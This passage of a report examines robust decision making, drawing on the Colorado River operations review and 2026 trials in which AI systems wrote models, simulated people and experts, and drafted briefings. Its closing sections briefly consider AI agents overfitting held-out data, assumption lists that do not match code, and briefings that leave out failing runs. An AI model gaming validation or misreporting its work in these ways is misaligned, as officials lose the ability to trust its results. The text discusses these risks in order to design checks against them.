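| Basic Coordination | 25% | 58% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 75% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 79% |
| Supply Driven | 24% | 71% or 80%, depending on who bears the cuts |

The Bureau of Reclamation tells readers to use such scores to rank the alternatives and not to read them as chances of success. It departs from this advice in the draft's summary table, where it explains the Powell score by saying that a higher percentage makes the lake "more likely" to stay above the critical level.

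The vulnerability chart describes the futures in which an alternative fails. The bureau summarised the flows in each future with 15 statistics, covering dry, normal and wet spells of different lengths. It then used PRIM on one statistic at a time, so every failure condition is a limit on a single quantity. For each statistic, it looked for the value above which about 90 percent of futures met the goal, or below which they did if the goal was threatened by wet years. It kept the statistic that best predicted failure on average across the alternatives.

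For Supply Driven and Lake Powell, the best statistic was the average flow in the driest ten years, and the line fell at 11.9 maf. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 maf, so the plan would probably let Powell fall below 3,500 feet if those flows recurred. Anyone who knows the river's history can make that comparison without deciding which of the five collections is right. Each chart also shows the Drying with Variability sequences, so readers can see how often a continued decline would cross the line.

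A limit on one quantity is much easier to explain than the three conditions that the Inland Empire managers struggled to communicate. But the 90 percent rule makes the line mean different things for different plans. Supply Driven fails in 912 of the 1,200 futures (76 percent) and passes in the other 288. If 90 percent of the futures above its line must pass, at most about 32 failures can lie above it, so nearly all of the plan's failures lie below it.

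A plan with the score of Maximum Operational Flexibility fails in only 13 percent of futures, or 156. Its pass rate is already close to 90 percent without a line, so the line has to cut off only a few dozen futures, and more than 100 of the 156 failures remain on the "safe" side. The low line of a robust plan therefore marks only the driest part of the range in which the plan can fail. The line also depends somewhat on the choice of sequences, since adding very wet futures raises the pass rate above it and allows the bureau to draw it lower.

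### What the draft found

The draft groups futures by their average flow over the first 20 years. It labels 12 to 14 maf "average", 10 to 12 "dry" and anything below 10 "critically dry". In average conditions, the main difference is between No Action and the other alternatives. In drier futures, there is a tradeoff between keeping water in the lakes and supplying the Lower Basin. Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility protect the reservoirs by making very large cuts. Basic Coordination and Supply Driven make smaller cuts but give the reservoirs less protection.

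Every alternative performs unacceptably in critically dry futures, as Carly Jerla, who coordinated the statement for the bureau, told a public meeting in January. Even under the two most protective plans, Mead is below 975 feet in more than half of all months. Under Basic Coordination and Supply Driven, Powell is low enough in over 60 percent of months to limit how much water the dam can release.

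The results for Basic Coordination were especially awkward because the Bureau of Reclamation had designed this plan as the one it could carry out if the states did not agree. The bureau found that, under this plan, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at some point in the first 20 years if the river averaged 13.1 maf or less. The average for the 20 years up to 2025 was 12.7 maf. With reservoirs low at the start, the lake would probably fall that far within five years if flows averaged 11.3 maf or less. The latest five-year average was 11.1 maf.

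Outside specialists read the draft's charts as showing that Basic Coordination missed important goals in about 30 to 35 percent of dry cases and 40 to 75 percent of critically dry ones. Those figures look milder than Basic Coordination's Powell score, which implies failure in 75 percent of all futures. This is mainly because some of the charts show the share of months in which a lake is too low, while under the score a future fails if Powell falls below 3,500 feet even once.

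### What outsiders could check

The public had 45 days to comment. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* reports 18,127 submissions, of which 785 were unique and most of the rest were form letters. The most useful submission for judging the method is a letter of 26 February from a group of people with long experience of the river.

They praised the bureau's attempt to show the public how each policy might perform under deep uncertainty, which they considered novel, but they objected to much of the analysis.

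Their most technical objection concerned demand. The bureau assumed that water use in the Upper Basin would follow a schedule that the Upper Basin states' own commission had drawn up in 2016. According to the letter, the schedule was about 40 to 50 percent above recent average use. The letter also noted that even the schedule's first year exceeded the commission's separate estimate of the most water the Upper Basin could use, 5.183 maf a year.

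Powell receives roughly the river's natural flow minus upstream use, so overstating that use by half a million acre-feet affects the lake much as reducing the river's flow by the same amount would. The 1,200 futures varied the river's flow and the starting levels but not this schedule of upstream use, so every failure condition in the draft depends on it. The bureau had also published tests with other demand schedules. The authors concluded from these that the effect on the main results in dry years was not large, although the high schedule increased the risk to Powell and the total cuts. They still thought that such an unrealistic figure damaged the credibility of the whole review.

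Other objections concerned the choice of futures and plans:

- Half of the individual years from 2000 to 2025 were dry or critically dry by the bureau's own definitions, so the authors wanted those conditions to be the focus.
- No alternative achieved the bureau's stated purpose in the driest futures. They asked for one plan that would perform well enough in dry conditions and another that would do so in critically dry ones, even if neither was politically acceptable.
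- No alternative required the Upper Basin to use less water.
- The draft put a monetary value on farm losses but not on losses to cities and industry.

The critics needed a list of assumptions, a record of past water use and a clear statement of what counted as failure, all of which the bureau had published. They did not need access to the model's code. This is good evidence that people can make substantial criticisms of an RDM study from its published inputs and results. The tests of other demand schedules were particularly helpful because they let the critics judge how much their own objection mattered.

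The authors were specialists, however, who knew what upstream use ought to look like, so the letter is not evidence that a farmer or a city councillor could have found the same problem. It also shows only the objections people made, and nothing in them suggests that those people would have found a subtle programming error in the reservoir model.

### The final plan

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), published on 31 July, added a Preferred Alternative, a ten-year framework within which officials will write detailed rules for about two years at a time. The framework allows cuts of up to 3.0 million acre-feet (maf) a year in the Lower Basin and releases from Lake Powell of between 5.0 and 12.0 maf. Officials must consult on further action if they expect Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet.

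This resembles the adaptive plans that RDM analysts often recommend, with reservoir levels as signposts. It also made the plan hard to test, because the detailed rules did not exist yet. The bureau modelled one plausible version, which it called the "Representative Preferred Alternative". The scores below are for that version, and the actual rules could perform better or worse.

| Alternative | Futures in which Powell never falls below 3,500 feet, 2027–2039 | Months with Powell above 3,500 feet in critically dry futures | Ten-year average flow at which Powell becomes vulnerable (maf) |
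|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 20% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 58% | 62% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 72% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 87% | 8.1 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the draft's, because the bureau ran 400 futures this time, one for each flow sequence, instead of 1,200. The two most protective plans kept their rankings, but Basic Coordination and Supply Driven, which had nearly equal scores in the draft, were now 16 points apart. The charts also give conflicting pictures of these two plans. Supply Driven passes in more futures, but its failure line lies at a higher flow, which makes it look more fragile. The two columns cover slightly different periods, and a single average cannot capture everything that lowers the lake.

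The final statement gives more attention to dry conditions, as requested in the letter. It divides flows below 12 maf into three groups instead of the draft's two, and compares them with the driest ten years on record. The bureau may have had its own reasons for this, since reservoir levels were still falling. The preferred plan still fails in the driest cases. As modelled, it leaves Mead below 975 feet in 49 percent of months in critically dry futures.

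The bureau judged that the preferred plan was "reasonably unlikely" to let either lake reach its critical level within ten years, because that would require the river's average flow to be about 15 percent lower than in its driest decade on record. This judgement relies on the past record and on probability, which the analysis was supposed to do without. In the same passage, the bureau warns that the decade ending in 2026 will probably set a new record low, at about 11.5 maf.

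More recent flows are lower still. In the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), a collection of essays by scholars of the river, Brad Udall and Jonathan Overpeck put the average for the last seven years at 10.3 maf. If flows over the next ten years averaged 2 percent less than that, the preferred plan would reach its failure line for Powell. Readers can work this out only because the bureau published the line along with its reassuring description.

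### The method and the politics

The analysis did not bring the seven states together, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) records that agreement on long-term operations "did not materialize". The states missed a deadline in November 2025, which CBS News reported had moved to 14 February 2026, and then missed the new one. In June, the bureau announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if they remained deadlocked (Myskow, *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, 2026). The Secretary of the Interior signed the decision on 21 August, along with rules for 2027 and 2028. By December, Nevada had started a lawsuit and Arizona had joined it, according to the Colorado River Research Group.

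RDM's developers hope that people who expect different futures can still agree on what to do. The Colorado case does not support that hope, despite years of training and a public tool. But it is not strong evidence against the hope either, because the states disagreed mainly about who should give up water and what their 1922 compact requires, rather than about the future. Analysts can use a failure condition to show how dry the river must become before a plan fails, but not to settle who should bear the loss.

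Cohen and Fernandez (2026), in *Utah is ‘encouraged’ while Arizona sees the feds’ Colorado River plan as ‘draconian’*, found that reactions to the final plan were also divided by basin. Opinions differed because the framework allows compulsory cuts of up to 3.0 maf in the Lower Basin, while the Upper Basin's contributions are voluntary and at most 0.2 maf a year. Officials in Utah and Arizona could therefore have agreed on every number in the analysis and still disagreed about the plan.

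The federal government did not choose its plan by robustness score either. Maximum Operational Flexibility protected Powell in 94 percent of futures, and the preferred plan did so in 58 percent. The Bureau of Reclamation defended its choice as a better balance between protecting the dams and limiting harm to water users. That is a political judgement, and the charts at least showed how much protection for Powell it gave up. Snider (2026), in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, described the government's approach as cautious but still likely to provoke legal fights.

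The method had its clearest effects earlier, in the design of the alternatives, but it may also have influenced how deep the cuts could go. In January, the plan that the bureau thought it could carry out alone had a maximum cut of 1.48 maf, and the analysis showed it failing under flows like those of recent years. By July, the bureau was prepared to impose cuts of up to 3.0 maf. However, the letter had meanwhile urged the bureau to use its full legal powers, and the winter had brought a record-low snowpack. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that both lakes had hit record lows in the weeks before the decision. Falling water levels would have pushed officials towards deeper cuts even without the simulations.

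## Early trials with AI-written models and simulated people

Specialists could criticise the Colorado analysis because its analysts had published their assumptions. In 2026, several research groups gave parts of this kind of work to AI systems, which wrote models, simulated the people in them, supplied inputs in place of experts, and drafted the briefing. Most of these trials tested whether AI could produce something usable, but few tested whether a reader could tell when the result was wrong.

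### From a description to a model

An RDM study begins with people describing a problem in ordinary language, which analysts then turn into a model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried to speed this up with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, the quicker of two versions of OpenAI's chatbot. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The user describes the problem, and the AI lists the parts of a model, such as the decisions, the goals and the deep uncertainties.
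2. The AI describes the problem from the viewpoints of different parties, each with its own decisions and goals.
3. The AI combines these viewpoints into one model.
4. The AI writes the model in Python, in a form that the EMA Workbench can run.

People check the result of every step, using a checklist for the first three and running tests on the code after the last. When something fails, they tell the AI what is wrong and it tries again.

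The researchers tried this on the Lake Problem and on an electricity market in which a wind-power company decides how much energy to offer each hour and at what price. For the market, they wrote a full description and a brief one that left out most of the details. They ran the procedure four times with each description and counted the corrections.

| Average corrections needed | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
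|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Adding viewpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combining them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the code | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the lake run that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, the code had three errors. It looked for an uncertain input in the list of constants, generated the random natural inflow incorrectly, and searched for the lake's tipping point between the wrong limits. The market code did not fully accept some offers that the market's rules required it to accept. Errors like these are dangerous because a program can run without crashing and still give wrong results.

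Once corrected, the lake code matched the EMA Workbench's version, apart from differences due to the random inflow. This is weak evidence that AI can model a new problem. The Lake Problem is a standard exercise with public code, so ChatGPT may have learned the answer in training. The researchers also had a correct version to compare with, which a town modeling a real lake would not have.

The comparison used only one setting, in which the lake loses 42 percent of its pollution each year. An RDM study would also run the model at much lower rates, where other errors could appear. For example, if the code searched for the tipping point only above 0.2, it would find the right answer at the tested setting but miss the tipping point of about 0.10 in a lake that loses only 10 percent a year. It might instead return about 9.9, the next level at which gains and losses balance, and the program would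 then count badly polluted lakes as safe.

The brief market description is the closest of the three to a real study. From it, the AI at first identified only 8 of the 29 components the researchers were looking for, and none of the eight deep uncertainties, which concerned how rival producers would price their energy. The researchers supplied the missing details. The AI also suggested that some of the model's constants might change in the long term, but the researchers had it remove this suggestion because their own description did not include it. Removing it made sense in a test with a prepared answer. But the constants include average demand and average wind output, and a company deciding whether to invest in wind power would want to know what happens if those change.

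The researchers did all the checking themselves. A manager at the wind company could probably have used the checklist to notice that the model lacked a penalty for delivering too little energy, but few managers could have written the test that exposed the faulty random inflow. The researchers also told the AI which two viewpoints to include, so the trial does not show whether it would have thought of a group the planners had overlooked.

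### A wrong model that passes the tests

ChatGPT 5.2 Instant is well behind the best systems available by the end of 2026, and newer systems may make fewer coding errors. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, tested newer systems and found a kind of error that is harder to catch. They used coding agents, AI systems that can write files, run programs and revise their own work. Each agent received a description of a physical device and recordings of its behavior, and had to deliver a working model, as an engineering office would for a client.

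The researchers tested 16 language models on four simulated devices and one real magnet. Two models, Opus 5 and gpt-5.6-sol, solved all four simulated tasks every time. Almost half of the models never matched the recordings to within the measurement noise.

One task was to model a battery-driven motor. One delivered model matched the recordings almost as closely as the noise allowed, including a recording the agent had not used for fitting. It also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. Yet in the first experiment it took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and put out 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is physically impossible. The agent had given one physical constant different values in two of the motor's equations, where it should have been the same. Other wrong values, including a battery voltage that was too low by a factor of about 1.87, cancelled the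 effect on everything the client had measured, so more measurements of the same kind would not have revealed the error.

Comparing energy in with energy out reveals it at once. A client who could not have built the model could still understand that comparison and make it from a few simulations. However, someone has to think of making the comparison, and Frochte and Schmidt added this check only after seeing a model that their earlier checks had missed or misjudged.

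Most of the failures were easier to find. On the simulated devices, 48 models followed the building rules but did not match the data closely enough. In 40 of these, the mismatch was already too large on the data the agent had used for fitting. The agent's report mentioned the mismatch in about half of those 40 cases, so a client could have caught it by reading the report. When the researchers stated the required accuracy in the task, the agents checked their results against it and more models passed.

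The person who had built the real magnet judged the models of it. Two of them behaved identically in the tests, but the builder would have adapted one for a new design and refitted the other. Making that judgement required an expert who could read the models' structure.

These devices are a favourable case because engineers can measure them repeatedly and know the physical laws involved. RDM was intended for systems with neither advantage. Frochte and Schmidt also found that models that passed the same tests gave different results outside the measured range. This matters for RDM because analysts deliberately run their models under conditions that nobody has measured.

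### Simulated crowds

An AI system can also play the people in a simulation. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people attending an outdoor university graduation ceremony. When a simulated person's situation changes, such as through an announcement or a nearby threat, a language model chooses that person's destination and gives a reason. An ordinary program then moves the crowd. Planners can add exits, place police, reword announcements and ask a simulated person to explain a decision. The researchers used gpt-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, to keep the simulation fast.

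Five emergency planners from one university team tried the system. Three of them had already helped the researchers work out what it should do. All five followed a guided tornado exercise, and then each spent 45 minutes planning alone for an active shooter. Three of the five then worked on the shooter scenario together.

The most useful discovery was that only one stadium exit had a ramp for wheelchair users. One planner noticed the problem when simulated people with accessibility needs crossed the whole stadium to reach that exit. The team had not raised it in earlier discussion exercises. Anyone can confirm it from a map of the stadium, so the finding doesn't depend on the simulated crowd behaving like a real one.

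Other lessons depend on the simulated crowd being realistic. One planner saw the crowd ignore his announcement and walk towards an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, then accepted that he had been planning around his own expectations. He may have been right to change his mind, but a real crowd might have followed the announcement, and the trial included no data on real crowds to check this against.

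The planners caught some faults. In the shooter scenario, one planner recognised that it was unrealistic for the simulated people to gather in orderly groups instead of scattering. She questioned several of them and learned that each group was trying to agree on a destination before moving. Another planner noticed that the simulated people gave very similar answers. Only one of the five planners had used simulation software before, so this is some evidence that people who know a subject can spot obvious errors in a model they could not have built.

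It does not show that they would spot small ones. The joint session had the fewest simulated deaths of any run, but the crowd reacted unrealistically to gunfire. A planner cannot tell by watching whether a better result comes from a better plan or from the crowd's unrealistic behaviour.

Li and colleagues had no comparison group using ordinary discussion exercises, and they leave structured validation of the simulation to future work. They say planners should use it to explore ideas, not to make forecasts. In the individual sessions, the planners created 14 simulations and chose by hand what to change in each. Such a small, hand-picked set can reveal a danger nobody had considered, but scenario discovery needs far more runs. The researchers also found that stories about particular simulated people would persuade colleagues more than statistics would. Because the simulation has more than 12,000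 people, a planner could find a story to support almost any argument.

### Simulated experts

Analysts often rely on experts for the ranges and relationships in a model, but experts are scarce and expensive. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) replaced them with a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050.

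The language model first played five experts who argued about which factors mattered and how they influenced each other. They settled on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy, each with three possible states. Scoring how every state of each factor helps or hinders every state of the others takes 15 × 14 × 9, or 1,890, judgements. The researchers used these scores to run 10,000 random simulations. The model then played ten stakeholders who chose one pathway, and three modellers who turned it into figures such as a carbon price.

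Ross and Ross report no comparison with real experts, and nobody intervened while the panels worked. The simulated experts rated their confidence in each score, and these ratings helped determine how much the simulations varied. The spread of the 10,000 results therefore depends partly on one AI system's confidence ratings for its own scores, and running more simulations would not correct errors in those ratings.

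The researchers also told the stakeholder panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and to screen out those with large, sudden changes that lacked a credible explanation. These criteria are sensible for choosing a central scenario for an energy model, but they would be poor for choosing futures for an RDM study, because an abrupt change may be what makes a plan fail.

The panels left a record of more than 250,000 words, which would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone who knows German energy policy but not modelling could look up a particular score and dispute the reasoning behind it. But the record can show only that the AI gave a plausible argument for a score, and real experts might have chosen a different one.

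Researchers in computer security have made that comparison, with mixed results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes simulated experts who estimated probabilities for a model of ransomware attacks. Their estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. However, the simulated experts differed less from one another than the humans did. Unlike the humans' estimates of risk, theirs did not always rise as the attacker's task became harder.

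*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports much weaker agreement. Its simulated experts answered a security survey that six human experts had taken. The simulated answers rarely matched the humans' or those of other AI models, and they changed somewhat when the researchers repeated the survey. The humans also disagreed widely among themselves, so there was often no shared view for an AI to match. The researchers recommend using simulated experts to explore ideas, not to replace individual experts.

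Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found the early agreement between simulated and human experts promising, but they considered human specialists the most valid source. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), AI plays both the experts and the mediator who runs the panel through rounds of estimates, and no human is involved after someone has set the question.

RDM analysts need simulated experts to reproduce how far informed people disagree, as well as their average answer. Suppose human experts put a river's lowest plausible inflow between 8 and 12 units, while simulated experts put it between 9.5 and 10.5. Both groups average 10, but analysts who use the lowest answer as the bottom of their range would start at 8 with the human panel and 9.5 with the simulated one. That difference is enough to change which plan looks safer in the earlier river example.

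A more cautious approach is to let AI propose inputs only within fixed limits. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) does this with a model of household solar adoption that the researchers had already calibrated. All six exploratory scenarios passed automatic rule checks. These limits exclude absurd inputs but can also exclude the surprises that a search for failures is meant to find.

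### Running more of the analysis

Zeng, Voinov and colleagues gave AI a much larger share of the work in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026). Their system collects background documents, creates simulated stakeholders and experts, and writes stories about the future. They tested it on the conflict over nitrogen pollution from Dutch farming, in three rounds covering 2026 to 2041. In each round, five simulated stakeholders argued, with the agriculture minister deciding on policy. Three simulated experts then assessed the effects, and the system wrote two possible outcomes and carried one forward.

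The test produced two complete pathways. This is not RDM, because the system did not run one plan through many futures or look for what the failures had in common. One of its conclusions, that other policies will not work until people can rely on emissions monitoring, resembles a failure condition. But the system had itself picked whether monitoring recovers or collapses as the main uncertainty, and the two pathways split on that, so it is unsurprising that monitoring looks decisive.

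A different AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the results. It rated four aspects strong and three adequate, and it found a real inconsistency in which the minister kept enacting policies while the legislature was supposedly deadlocked. It also warned readers not to mistake a coherent story for a reliable prediction. However, it judged the story from the system's own files, so its grades are weak evidence of how Dutch farmers or officials would behave. Farmers and officials could judge parts of the story themselves. For example, a farmer could object to the phrase "organized science denial" in the AI's summary of the conflict as unfair without knowing anything about modelling.

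*AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) automates a different part of the work, the search for a better design. A coding agent changes the design of an energy system, runs a simulator, and uses the result to choose the next change, while separate scripts enforce the rules. An RDM analyst would also want the agent to keep a design fixed and look for conditions in which that design fails.

### Writing the briefing

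The people who decide on a plan may see only a summary of the results. In *EpiNarrate*, Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026) used AI to write summaries of COVID-19 projections from a group of modelling teams. The projections covered several scenarios, each combining a booster policy with an assumption about how well the virus would evade immunity.

Their system, built on the language model Gemma 4, calculates possible statements before it writes any text. Rules limit which scenarios it can compare. For instance, it can compare a scenario with boosters for everyone to one with no boosters if both use the same assumption about immunity. The researchers tested the system on three sets of projections and compared the results with expert-written summaries. They also asked GPT 5.5 to write summaries directly from the data.

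| Set of projections | EpiNarrate: correct numerical claims | EpiNarrate: experts' findings covered | GPT 5.5: correct numerical claims | GPT 5.5: experts' findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 17 | 100% of 26 | 62% | 100% of 15 | 28% |
| Round 18 | 89% of 34 | 44% | 88% of 28 | 40% |
| Round 19 | 100% of 30 | 78% | 100% of 13 | 35% |

Another AI system checked the numbers, and the researchers warn that it sometimes marked correct figures as wrong. The comparison also favoured EpiNarrate because GPT 5.5 received only a sample of the data, so it may have missed some findings. Experts rated how interesting some state-level results were, but the researchers did not test whether officials understood the summaries or made better decisions with them.

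Any reader would notice some mistakes, such as when Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers also tested, described one set of COVID-19 projections as a study of influenza. With some patience, a reader could also check a figure against the published tables. Omissions are much harder to notice. In round 19, every number in GPT 5.5's summary was correct, but the summary covered only about a third of what the experts had considered important. An AI-written briefing on the renewable-energy plan could likewise state all three conditions for high costs correctly but omit that they do not account for every expensive run.

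## What people can check when they cannot check the model

Suppose a city has a 20-year water plan. An AI system has written a model of the river and the city's supply, run it under many assumptions and searched the runs for failures. Nobody in the mayor's office can read the code. The office receives a one-sentence finding that the plan fails if demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and inflow is under 11 units.

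That sentence claims that the plan usually fails in model runs inside this box and seldom fails in runs outside it. It also claims that the real river and city behave enough like the model for the box to matter. Arzamasov and Böhm write that a discovered scenario is meant to describe the inner workings of a "black-box" simulation, which covers only the first claim. Bankes made the same distinction when he wrote that anyone who wants to apply an insight from a run to a real problem has to establish its relevance outside the model.

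If the model runs quickly, an official who cannot program can test the claim about the model in an afternoon. The claim about the world is much harder to test, and people can easily assume that confirming the first claim also confirms the second.

### Sixty fresh runs

Suppose the original runs sampled demand growth evenly from 0 to 4 percent and inflow evenly from 8 to 20 units. The box covers half of one range and a quarter of the other, so it holds one eighth of the futures. The official asks for 60 new futures drawn at random from outside the box and checks only whether the plan passes in each.

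If a share f of the futures outside the box fail, the chance that 60 random ones all pass is (1 − f)⁶⁰. When f is 5 percent, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. Sixty passes in a row would therefore be a surprising result if the failure rate were 5 percent or more, and the official can say with 95 percent confidence that it is lower. The number of runs needed depends on how low a rate the official wants to establish:

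| Failure rate outside the box is below | Runs needed if all pass | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Even with a limit of 5 percent, many failures could lie outside the box, because there are seven times as many futures outside it as inside. If 80 percent of the futures in the box fail, those failures make up 10 percent of all futures. A failure rate of 5 percent outside would add another 4.4 percent, so the box would cover only about 70 percent of the failures. An official who wants to treat the sentence as a complete list of dangers should ask for 299 runs. If all of them pass, the box would cover at least 92 percent of the failures.

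The test also depends on who draws the futures. With a true failure rate of 5 percent, about one in 22 batches of 60 futures will contain no failures by luck. Someone who quietly ran 20 batches would have a 61 percent chance of getting at least one such batch to show. The official can prevent this by choosing the starting number for the random draw after the analysts have committed to the box.

These checks provide no evidence about the river. Suppose the AI system double-counted the treated wastewater that the city returns to its supply. Every run would then include 2 units of water that do not exist. With fast growth, the plan would actually fail at any inflow under 13, but the model would show it failing only under 11. About six of the 60 random futures should have fast growth and an inflow between 11 and 13. The model would show the plan passing in all six, and even 60,000 runs would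 not reveal the mistake, because each would include the same extra water.

### Opaque results that people have reason to trust

People already rely on some results that nobody can follow step by step. An AI hurricane model, for example, is a neural network trained on past weather, and a forecaster cannot read through its calculations to learn why it predicts that a storm will turn north. But within days the forecaster can measure how far the storm's actual position was from the predicted one.

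Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, call tasks of this kind "weather-like". A weather model that issues a forecast every six hours for five years leaves about 7,300 forecasts to compare with what happened. Forecasters can learn from this record how large the errors usually are at each range, and how far ahead the model remains more useful than the historical average for the time of year. The record for hurricanes grows more slowly, because there are few storms in a season and forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. It also can't rule out a storm unlike any before it. Still, the record is direct evidence about the world, and people can use it without understanding the network.

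The same reasoning can justify using a model known to be wrong. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, describes a RAND system called DRIVE, which scheduled repairs of aircraft parts for the US Air Force. It assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data showed. A prototype at one depot nevertheless seemed to schedule repairs as promised. Hodges argues that the false assumption was irrelevant as long as the Air Force judged the system by its results. He adds that nobody should test such a system on its own model, because that would be the easiest possible test.

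Readers can trust a machine-checked mathematical proof without knowing how an AI system found it. The proof may be too long for anyone to follow, but it is written in a formal language that a proof checker can read. The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Readers still have to trust the checker, which many other people use and examine, and make sure that the statement it checked is the one they care about.

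This works because mathematics is a closed system, in which the meanings of symbols are fixed and do not depend on measurements. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) use this term in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, and accept that someone might verify an algorithm inside a larger model in this way. For the city, a proof could show that the code carries out a written set of equations exactly. That would rule out slips like the ones researchers found in ChatGPT's code for the lake model. It would not show that the equations describe the river, and it would succeed even if the written equations already contained the double counting.

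A 20-year water plan normally has neither safeguard. It produces only one outcome, and by the time the city knows that outcome, the model and the AI system that wrote the model will be long out of date. Thompson and Smith call such tasks "climate-like". A proof checker cannot determine how much rain will fall or how many people will move to the city, so officials have to combine several weaker checks.

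### Five checks on one briefing

The table lists five possible errors behind the city's sentence and shows which checks could reveal them. "Late" means after the city has begun to carry out the plan.

| Error | Fresh runs | Second model | Past episodes | Expert review of assumptions | Signposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong structure:** the model counts returned wastewater twice | No | Yes, unless it has the same error | Sometimes | Only if the list describes that part of the model | Late |
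| **Missing uncertainty:** a town upstream may take more water | No | Only if its builders chose their own inputs | Only if it has happened before | Yes | Late |
| **Ranges too narrow:** no run has an inflow below 8 | Only if they use wider ranges | Only if its builders chose their own ranges | Yes, if the records include a lower inflow | Yes | Late |
| **Badly set threshold:** only shortages above 3 units count as failure | Only if they report the size of each shortage | No | Yes, if people remember a smaller shortage | Yes | Late |
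| **Selective cases:** whoever prepared the briefing left out failing runs | Yes | Sometimes | No | Only with a full record of the runs | Rarely |

Fresh runs work best against selective reporting. Suppose the plan also fails in 8 percent of the futures outside the box, and someone removed those runs before the search. The chance that 60 fresh runs would all pass is 0.7 percent, so the official would almost certainly find out. But fresh runs of the reported combination would not reveal whether the preparer had tested six plans or four thresholds and reported the most flattering combination. To check that, the official would need a log of everything the preparer tried, which is easy to keep when a computer does the work.

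It also helps if each run records the size of the shortage, not just a pass or a fail. The official can then see how the results change if a shortage of 1 unit counts as failure, without rerunning the model.

The most direct way to check a model's structure is to build a second model. If the second model gives a danger level of 13, the official knows that at least one model is wrong and has a precise question to ask. This check is weaker when the two models share sources of error. Suppose, with invented figures, that each model has a 20 percent chance of a serious error. If the errors are unrelated, both models will be wrong 4 percent of the time. If the same AI system writes both from the same description, and half of its errors come from misreading that description, both will be wrong about 11 percent of the time, and in most of those cases they will agree with each other.

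The best second model may be a very small one that people can inspect, as Bankes preferred. For the city, this could be one page of arithmetic: next year's stored water equals this year's, plus inflow and returned wastewater, minus demand and losses. The page would leave out a great deal, but it would include the wastewater only once, and an engineer could work through a dry decade by hand.

The official can test the model against a past drought by asking an analyst to enter that drought's inflows and demand and see whether the model reproduces the shortages the city had. A clear mismatch is strong evidence of a fault, but a match is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because different models can fit the same record and two errors can cancel out, as they did in the AI-built motor model that put out more energy than it took in. If the water model included 2 units of wastewater that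 didn't exist and overstated leakage by 2 units, it would fit every past drought but give wrong results as soon as the city repaired its pipes.

Oreskes and colleagues also doubt tests in which modellers fit a model to half of a record and check it against the other half. In practice the check usually fails, the modellers adjust the model again, and the second half becomes part of the fitting. An AI agent told to keep working until its model matches the data would do the same thing faster. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological models with later events. None of the models had predicted accurately, either because their basic picture of the system was wrong or because conditions changed in ways the modellers had not expected.

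Old records are more reliable for questions that need no model. If the river once fell to 7 units, a range that stops at 8 is too narrow. If residents remember a shortage of 2 units as a disaster, the city should not define failure as a shortage of more than 3.

Expert review is the best way to find a missing uncertainty. A hydrologist who reads that upstream use stays constant for 20 years will ask why, as critics of the Colorado draft questioned its schedule of upstream use. Helgeson argues that it is particularly important for qualified outsiders to "look under the hood" because these tools are technically complex. But when the code is unreadable, reviewers depend on the list of assumptions, and an AI system may write a list that does not match its code.

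Reviewers can partly solve this problem by changing an assumption, predicting how the result should change, and comparing their prediction with the model's output. Suppose they reduce the returned wastewater by 1 unit. The city has 1 unit less to use, so the danger level for inflow should rise by 1. In the faulty model it rises by 2, from 11 to 13, because the model counts the lost unit twice. The reviewers have found the error without reading the code. But they had to know how a water system works and think to test the wastewater assumption, and a model with hundreds of assumptions would have many others to test.

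Signposts let people keep checking after the decision. If shortages begin when growth is fast and inflow settles at 12, the city learns that the box was wrong. If inflow drops below 8, the city learns that it is in conditions no run covered. Thompson and Smith describe forecasting systems that show a "purple light" when a model enters unexplored conditions, to warn users not to interpret the results as usual. The city could attach a similar warning to its plan, but by the time the warning appears, it may be too late to build a reservoir.

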